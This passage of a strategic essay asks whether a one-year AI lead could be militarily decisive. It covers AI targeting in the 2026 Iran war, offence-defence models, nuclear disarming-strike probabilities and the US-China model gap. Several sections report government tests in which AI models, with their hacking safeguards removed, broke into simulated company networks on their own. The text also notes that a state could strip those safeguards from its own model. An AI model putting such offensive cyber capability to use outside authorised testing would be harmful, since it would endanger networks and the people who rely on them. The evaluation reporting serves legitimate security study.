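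Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate labour, so that rapidly multiplying robot factories would produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. If this happened soon enough, it would remove Weisiger's supply constraint. But Aschenbrenner estimates that the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, with the leader far ahead of everyone else "within at most a decade". At 30% a year, a one-year head start over an otherwise equal rival would give the leader 1.3 times the rival's output. If the leader could field 1.3 times as many weapons, the square law would make that equivalent to a 1.7-fold gain in effectiveness. That would be useful, but far smaller than the coalition's advantage in 1991. A one-year lead would give an overwhelming advantage in production only if growth were much faster, or if the rival's growth never took off.

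Weisiger also points to the political limits of military superiority. He cites the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq and notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons. He doubts that AI propaganda would make occupation easier, because no message, however well written, will persuade people to act against their core interests, and a population that suspects AI propaganda may resist harder.

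This is a strong argument about governing a hostile country, but many wars have smaller aims. The coalition in 1991 wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, and it could achieve that without the consent of Iraqi civilians. Sinking an invasion fleet or seizing an island is a similar task. A military lead produces a political result most directly when force alone can achieve it, without the enemy's agreement.

### What AI did in the campaign against Iran

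The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the war, Operation Epic Fury, aimed to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that Iran never got nuclear weapons, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

The Maven system did much of the work of organising the strikes. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then helped to identify targets, match each one with the best-placed American unit and suggest how to attack and with which weapon. Anthropic's Claude, which had been part of Maven since late 2024, let commanders draw up lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the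 system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts that pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two editions of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, give totals of about 6,000 targets after 13 days and more than 11,000 after 29. *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 by day 38. Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days between them gives the approximate daily pace.

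| Period | New targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The pace fell by more than three-quarters while the use of AI surged, with Maven's classified usage rising by 89% from one month to the next. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven that credits the programme with handling up to 5,000 targets in a day, far more than the forces struck on any day. Finding targets on a screen therefore probably did not hold the campaign back after the first day. Aircraft, weapons and the number of targets still worth hitting are more likely limits.

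It is also unclear how much of the first day's pace came from AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Claude to generate and rank the roughly 1,000 targets. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven with Claude had suggested "hundreds". General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told reporters that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets (The Washington Times, 2026). These accounts are consistent if people had built most of the list beforehand and AI helped to extend, update and rank it. A war in which a country had to find its targets after the fighting began would give better evidence of what AI can do in a day.

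### The school in Minab

On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Klare says it killed over 170 people, mostly pupils. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. Klare says AI's role is unclear, and American officials blamed human error rather than the new technology. AP (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published any findings more than 120 days later.

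CNN's later reporting suggests that the demand for speed contributed to the mistake. According to Egypt Independent, sources told CNN that the military's databases contained warnings that the information was badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were in the platform staff used to develop targets. If this is right, the necessary information was available and the people in charge chose not to spend time on it.

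Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines can reduce errors by checking each other. This works only if someone has time to act on the check. Having people review a thousand targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, which twenty officers could finish in a little over eight hours. Careful review at this scale is therefore possible if a force assigns enough people to it. If AI multiplies the number of targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention.

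### What the campaign achieved

The campaign did great military damage to Iran. The first day's strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that after about a month, American sources believed the United States had destroyed a third of Iran's missiles and drones and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. CENTCOM counted more than 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. By the end of June, seven American service members had been killed in action and 417 wounded.

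The destruction did not end the war. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum on 17 June, but by the end of June the Lead Inspector General described the talks as deadlocked and the hostilities as continuing. A second truce followed, but in August Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that neither diplomatic effort had produced a lasting agreement. In December, as the war entered its tenth month, Washington was relying on economic pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war, at 2026-end* (2026).

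*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces Iran's resilience to the "mosaic defence", a doctrine its Revolutionary Guards adopted in 2005. Iran had spread command among many local leaders so that they could keep fighting after an attack killed those at the top. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and struck the Gulf states. For decades, American planners had regarded the strait as the main risk of a war with Iran, yet officials told NBC that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it.

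The mosaic defence also protects against the confusion that Boyd predicted for a side whose leaders can't keep up. Iran didn't have to match the speed of the American staff, because it had made many of its most important decisions years before the war and had given local commanders the authority to carry them out. The Americans chose their targets well by their own standards, but deciding faster could not correct a mistaken view of what Iran would do about the strait.

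The analyst Matthew Kroenig does not see the result as an Iranian success. He argues, according to Infobae's *Operación Epic Fury* (2026), that the United States failed to land a final blow but left the regime more fragile than at any time since 1979. His view can be reconciled with Shuker and Milburn's, because a government can lose most of its missiles and much of its navy and still refuse the terms on offer. But Shuker and Milburn's claim in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace" looks exaggerated, since neither side had obtained a settlement five months later.

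### Why China would be a different opponent

Iran was so much weaker than the United States in the air that the campaign can't show what AI added. American aircraft would have done enormous damage even without Maven. Measuring AI's contribution would require a similar campaign fought without it, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor comparison because its aims, weapons and forces were different.

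A peer would also attack the networks and bases that made the American tempo possible. Watson expects that a war with China would bring cyber-attacks on the networks that the United States uses to mobilise and coordinate its forces. Chinese missiles could threaten the airfields and ships that American strikes are launched from, and China would have its own AI to find American units, move its launchers and correct its mistakes. Fear of nuclear retaliation would limit what each side attacked. Maven has not yet faced an enemy able to do all of this, so its performance over Iran is weak evidence that it would keep working against one.

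The difficulties of the Iran war are a better guide to a war against a stronger opponent than the successes are, because such an opponent would make most of the difficulties worse. The Inspector General put the operation's cost at $33.4 billion by late June, including $22.3 billion, or two-thirds, for munitions. A force that used weapons at that rate against Iran would need far more of them against China, whose factories could replace losses on a scale that Iran's could not.

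## Whether AI favours attack, defence or a disarming strike

The value of a temporary lead against an opponent as strong as China depends partly on whether AI makes it easier to attack or to defend. Strategists call this the *offence-defence balance*. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used it to explain why states that only want to be safe can still end up in conflict. When one state builds up its forces for protection, its neighbours may feel threatened and do the same. He argued that this problem eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when governments can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. AI that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as either, because a government can use the same model to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's.

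The blogger tecunningham (2025) quotes a measure of the balance between attack and defence that compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose two armies are the same size and the leader's AI doubles the strength of each of its units. The leader can then attack successfully if attackers need one and a half times the defender's strength, but not if they need three times, and it loses this advantage once the follower's AI catches up.

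The balance between attack and defence matters especially when a lead lasts only a year. If attacking is easy, the leader can take an island or sink a fleet in that time, and the follower may be unable to undo the loss after it catches up. A follower that can defend itself easily can hold what it has and wait until it catches up.

### How more effort on both sides can help the defender

The balance between attack and defence can change even when neither side gets ahead. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), built simple models of ground invasions and of cyber-attacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

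An article in War on the Rocks uses software to explain why greater effort by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. As both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker at first finds more that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw that anyone could find, leaving the attacker none to exploit.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*).

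| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The table assumes both sides improve together, whereas a lead means one side improves first. If the attacker can find 90% of the flaws while the defender still finds only 50%, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average. When the defender also reaches 90%, the average falls to 1.8. A lead also becomes less valuable as both sides get close to finding every flaw. An attacker that finds 99% of the flaws against a defender that finds 90% has only about two to use.

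The example treats the two searches as independent. If rival models tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. But the example also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and repairs can take months.

Something similar can happen on land. An attacker can go around an army that is too small to cover a long border, but has to break through one that is large enough to man the whole line.

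### RAND's four competitions

AI may help attackers in one kind of fighting and defenders in another, so Burdette and colleagues (2026) divided war into four contests and considered each separately in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military.

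They expect AI to favour quantity over quality. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and a force can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a robotic fighter roughly similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20.

The team's benchmark for quality is the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. By Lanchester's square law, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 jets that were each nine times as lethal as a drone. If each jet cost as much as a J-20, the drones would cost about a third less in total than the jets.

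The RAND team suggests that nine to one is about the best ratio any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. A single aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for such a limit, and a swarm wins by numbers only if enough of it can reach the fight at once. Still, the argument is a problem for a leader whose advantage lies in software and whose rival has more factories. Numbers don't favour either attack or defence in general, since cheap drones can overwhelm an enemy's air defences or defend a strait against an invasion fleet.

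The second contest is between hiding and finding. The RAND team expects hiders to keep up with finders, although many people expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. Hiders would use what the team calls "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and occasionally reveal real units to add to the confusion.

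The team argues partly from the fact that combining data from many sensors is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary software finds good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems. The team's better argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

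Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys, and the enemy's AI classifies each object correctly 90% of the time. On average, the AI will identify nine launchers correctly and mistake nine decoys for launchers. If the enemy fires one missile at each, half of its missiles will hit decoys and one launcher will survive. With 99% accuracy, it would waste only about one missile in twelve. A better model could help the attacker a lot, but only if the sensors detect some difference between launchers and decoys, such as in heat or radar reflection.

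Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already argued that misdirection had the advantage, and Geist is one of the RAND study's seven authors. China's army seems to share this view. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe training in "counter-AI warfare", in which troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an enemy's systems, and to notice when their own AI is wrong. Such deception is a cheap way for a follower to reduce the value of the leader's models. But a trick that works on last year's model may fail against a new one, and the follower can't easily test it on a model it has never seen.

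The RAND team's third contest is between centralised and decentralised command. The team expects armed forces to keep using a compromise called *mission command*, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. It doesn't expect AI to shift every decision to one system at headquarters or to autonomous swarms. ScienceBlog reports that the team expects mission command to last because the main obstacle is a lack of information, which better software doesn't remove. A company under fire and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Better communications could narrow that gap, but a capable enemy would jam them. A country ahead in AI would therefore gain less than it might hope from giving its top generals a superior model.

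The last contest is between cyber offence and cyber defence. Attackers start with an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND team thinks AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. But defenders' AI systems also become targets, and an attacker who takes over the AI guarding a network may gain access to the whole network.

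The team advises the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Most of these would also help a follower survive until it caught up. The team also says the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best, whether or not it has the best algorithm. The argument about better code applies only in the long term, because armed forces will keep using their old software for years.

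### Cyber-attack as the best case for a short lead

A state can launch a cyber-attack largely without waiting for new factories or weapons, and with enough computing power it can run thousands of copies of its best model. Human planning has often slowed these attacks. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that forces must plan and coordinate cyber operations well in advance, which can keep them from achieving their military aims. It thought sufficiently capable AI could remove this obstacle, although the systems of September 2025 showed only early signs of this ability.

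Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate in March 2025 that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon" and with it a large first-mover advantage (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike". The victim would be unable to retaliate by cyber means but would still have its missiles.

The best recent evidence of how quickly such abilities can appear comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder networks, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security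 and no deliberately planted weak route. In December the institute published the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that the two Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier tests. It had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

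OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A state four months behind could have had a model that never got through this network while its rival had one that always did. The general trend in time horizons would suggest a much smaller difference over four months.

Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found modest gains on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. If an attack has 40 steps and all of them must work, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the attack 13% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. These figures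 are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step.

The test was easier than a wartime attack in important ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details but effectively started where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

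The institute also tested the models without the safeguards that limit hacking in public use. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't expect the same results, but the test is more relevant to war because a government could have the safeguards removed from its own country's best model. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The institute regards the results as a lower bound on what the Astra models can do.

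Irregular's tests of evasion, the ability to avoid detection, showed almost no improvement, with GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. GPT-6 Astra also did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. An attacker planning to disable an air-defence network on the first night of a war may have to stay hidden inside it for months, which Zero Energy did not test. There is therefore strong evidence of a sudden jump in the ability to break into networks, but only weak evidence of a jump in avoiding detection.

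### The defender's reply

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Software companies have started doing this on a large scale. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand in its core the month before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) also predicts that AI will help overstretched security teams detect attacks and repair vulnerabilities.

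But defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, explained why in September. An attacking model gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malicious program runs and makes contact. A defending model often has no clear signal of whether it has made anything safer. It also works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the organisation it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each change. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield, but Chismon said that making such systems safe enough to act alone was an unsolved problem.

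Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and many relied on cheap open models. So the attacks of 2026 mostly took advantage of slow repairs, and they provide little evidence of what a state could do with a model that nobody else has.

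In that case, how long the leader can exploit a flaw depends on the length of its lead and how long the follower takes to make repairs. If the leader's model can find a flaw 12 months before the follower's can, and the follower then needs three months to fix all its affected computers, the leader can use the flaw for up to 15 months. During that time, the leader can also use the model to repair its own networks, which makes cyber retaliation less dangerous.

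But the leader struggles to keep this advantage to itself. Both sides use some of the same software, so when an American company publishes a fix, Chinese engineers can install it too. If the US government instead keeps a flaw secret so that it can attack, American computers with that flaw stay exposed. An attack can also reveal the flaw, because the victim can study the attack and fix the flaw. A leader would therefore do best to save its discoveries for one large attack, timed so that aircraft or ships could exploit the disruption before the enemy restored its systems.

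*AI in Cyber Conflict* from the Irregular Warfare Initiative predicts that AI will benefit attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term, which is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would suggest. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines how AI would affect nine arguments for a general advantage to attackers and nine for defenders, and finds no single answer. The short term matters most for a state with a one-year lead, and the evidence for that period favours the attacker. A surprise cyber-attack might decide the opening of a campaign, particularly if the victim's forces depend on a few networks, but disarming a nuclear power is much harder.

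### What a disarming strike must achieve

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman consider a military advantage decisive only if it undermines this capability. They note that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritise "highly survivable systems", so that neither would have an incentive to strike first.

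Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat even these systems. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside enemy territory, and that missile defence could improve dramatically. He doesn't work out what building these technologies would involve.

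In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's weapons instead of its cities, would be easiest in peacetime, without warning. Most of the target's weapons would then be in places the attacker already knew, such as silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. The attacker would still have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the enemy could fire. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least fifteen minutes to assess a warning and order a launch.

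Some weapons would probably survive a disarming strike, so the attacker would also need missile defence. Pimpale considers current defences grossly inadequate, since the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out after 11 warheads and have only about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. Pimpale thinks the attacker would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

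### Why 95% is nowhere near enough

The attacker needs extremely high reliability because it has to succeed against every weapon. If it destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *q*, and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all of them with probability *qⁿ*. The table applies this to 60 launchers with one warhead each. With missile defence, *q* is the chance of stopping each warhead on the ground or in flight.

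| Launchers destroyed | Surviving warheads intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Chance that no more than two get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 3 | 4.6% | 42% |
| 99% | None | 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | None | 0.06 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 98% | 0.06 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A force with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has less than a 5% chance of destroying all 60. If its chance against each launcher is 99.9%, its chance of destroying them all rises to about 94%. Missile defence can make up the difference, but only if it is very good. An attacker willing to lose two cities would have much better odds, which is why Pimpale treats the attacker's tolerance for retaliation as one of the main factors.

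Larger arsenals are even harder to disarm. According to Pimpale, a secret American study found in 1983 that new MX missiles might, on generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying all of them would have been only about 25%.

In a real attack, the outcomes of the strikes would not be independent. If the attacker's software had a hidden fault, or the enemy had a tunnel the attacker didn't know about, many strikes could fail together. In the extreme case, all the strikes would succeed or fail together. With a 95% success rate, the attacker would then have a 95% chance of destroying all 60 launchers, much higher than if the strikes were independent, and a 5% chance of destroying none and facing the whole arsenal.

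A force would also find it very hard to know that its success rate was 99.9%. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It can test individual missiles and sensors, but it can't rehearse the attack against the actual enemy. AI could run millions of simulations, but their results would still depend on the planners' assumptions about where the launchers were and how quickly the enemy would react. For this reason, Weisiger's doubt that rational leaders would attempt such a strike is well founded, even if AI greatly improves the weapons.

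Submarines are the hardest part of the problem, because one that the attacker misses can carry a dozen or more missiles. Pruet and colleagues, in their paper for OpenAI, imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

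The example is hypothetical, but the hider does have a real weakness, because a navy uses its submarines for decades and can't quickly make an old hull quieter, while the enemy can keep improving its sensors and software. Even with better science, the enemy would still need sensors across large areas of ocean to track every submarine. Before those were in place, the hider could respond by keeping its submarines in protected waters, using decoys or relying more on missiles on land.

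### How long the forces would take to build

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI to be ready for a disarming strike. If its rival takes 12 months to match the AI the leader had at the start of that period, the rival will then have one to four years to use that AI to work on countermeasures before the leader is ready. The leader will still be ahead during that time.

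To finish within its one-year lead, the leader would have to build everything two to five times faster than Pimpale expects. Better AI could greatly shorten the design work but would speed up the rest less, since Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research. Putting 100,000 interceptors into space would mean launching an average of 137 a day for two years, or 274 a day to finish in one. Robot factories might eventually make that possible, but the leader would have to build them first.

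Pimpale set the scenario in the mid-2030s and assumed that AI would keep improving at the pace of recent years. Progress in 2026 suggests that the necessary AI could arrive sooner. That would let the programme start earlier, but it wouldn't by itself make rockets and sensors quicker to build. An intelligence explosion might also speed up construction, so anyone who expects one has reason to take a one-year lead more seriously than these estimates imply.

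The defender can also adapt. Pimpale thinks the defender could dig tunnels and build decoys relatively quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against missiles. But the leader's better AI could help it find answers to each countermeasure faster than the defender invents new ones. The outcome would depend heavily on cost, because even a faster attacker can fall behind if a decoy costs the defender much less than it costs the attacker to identify or destroy.

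Secrecy would help the leader, and Pimpale suggests that the leader might disguise weapons in orbit as data centres. But spies could expose the plan, and a rival that discovered it might attack before the system was complete. Announcing the programme might instead persuade the rival to give in without a war, though the rival would then know what it had to counter.

A state could prepare a cyber-attack on the enemy's warning and command systems more quickly than any other part of a disarming strike. The attack might delay an order to retaliate long enough for missiles to arrive. But it would not destroy the enemy's warheads, and the attacker could not be sure that every crew had lost contact with its commanders or that none had orders to fire if cut off. A government that feared such an attack could send more submarines to sea, disperse its mobile launchers and prepare to fire as soon as its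 sensors detected incoming missiles. These steps would make a disarming strike much harder, but preparing to fire on warning would also increase the risk of a false alarm starting a nuclear war.

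## How rivals close the gap by copying and buying

If a disarming strike takes two to five years to prepare, the follower has just as long to improve its own AI. Instead of repeating all of the leader's research, it can read the leader's papers, download or steal its models, train its own models on their answers, hire its staff and buy the same chips. By every recent measure, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones, and shortcuts like these are a large part of the reason.

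### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model trailed proprietary ones. He counted from the first day a public proprietary model scored at least as well on an index of many tests to the day the open-weight model's developer published its weights. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

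The size of the gap depends on the date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because another 29 days passed without a better open model. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. When the new weights arrived about 100 days later, Kimi K3 was more than six months behind. The gap is therefore smallest on the day a follower releases its weights. But some users get a model before its weights are public. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was already trying the model through Moonshot's online service on 23 October.

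The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a much wider gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, although it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. CAISI's scoring method, borrowed from school exams, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12.5 times as good. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

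DeepSeek's own published results put the same model only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test built by CAISI, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which American models did best. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. An armed force will use its models on unpublished problems, so private tests are probably the better guide.

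Analysts also measure the gap in months differently. New models appear at intervals, so the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the answer depends on whether one counts from the leader's model just above the follower or the one just below. Raschka counts from the model above, which makes the gap look shorter, while CAISI fits trend lines. The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months and 8 index points behind on average since January 2026, but it also found that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take seven months.

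Other organisations have followed the gap for longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's institute, UK AISI, covers only hacking, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models on a general index. The most quoted figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which is summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure is based on Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

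| Measure | How the gap has moved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | Between 4 and 14 months since 2023, 7 on average | A long average says little about late 2026 |
| CAISI, Chinese models | About 8 months | Newest Chinese model dates from April 2026 |
| UK AISI, open models at hacking | 6–10 months for most of 2025, 4–7 in July 2026 | Covers one kind of ability |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months in December 2024, 3.4 in June 2026 | Depends on a single index |
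| Raschka, open models at launch | 130 days in January 2025, 64 in November 2026 | Catches the follower at its best |
| Stanford AI Index, Chinese models on Arena | 17% in 2023, 2.7% in 2026 | A percentage can't show how many months the gap is worth |

The last row is the least informative. If two models have Arena ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, the gap is 2.7% and people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave that preference unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. It is also easy to misread when the gap narrowed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, citing the previous year's Index, reports that it fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If both editions calculated the gap in the same way, it has not narrowed since. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous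 year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).

Eric Schmidt's earlier estimate that mid-tier models were 18 months to two years behind dates from the start of this period. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* estimates that no open model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2023, until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That estimate is open to dispute, since Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the frontier.

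A model with a good general score can still be much weaker at a particular task. In July 2026 Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a supposed US lead of six to twelve months might be gone. A week later, Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on a hacking test run by British and American government testers, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser.

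Moonshot then closed part of the gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three simulated networks, the October model matched one that Anthropic had released in June, and that the gap in hacking ability had stayed about the same since the summer. As of late 2026, Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind, and the lag is more likely to be in the upper half of that range for difficult, unfamiliar work.

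### Published research and falling costs

A rival can learn the leader's ideas from published papers almost at once. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that nobody can keep such ideas exclusive for long. He notes that the number of AI papers on the main preprint server grew from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. Though short of chips, DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, by recombining techniques from Western research. Within months, other Chinese laboratories had built on DeepSeek's work.

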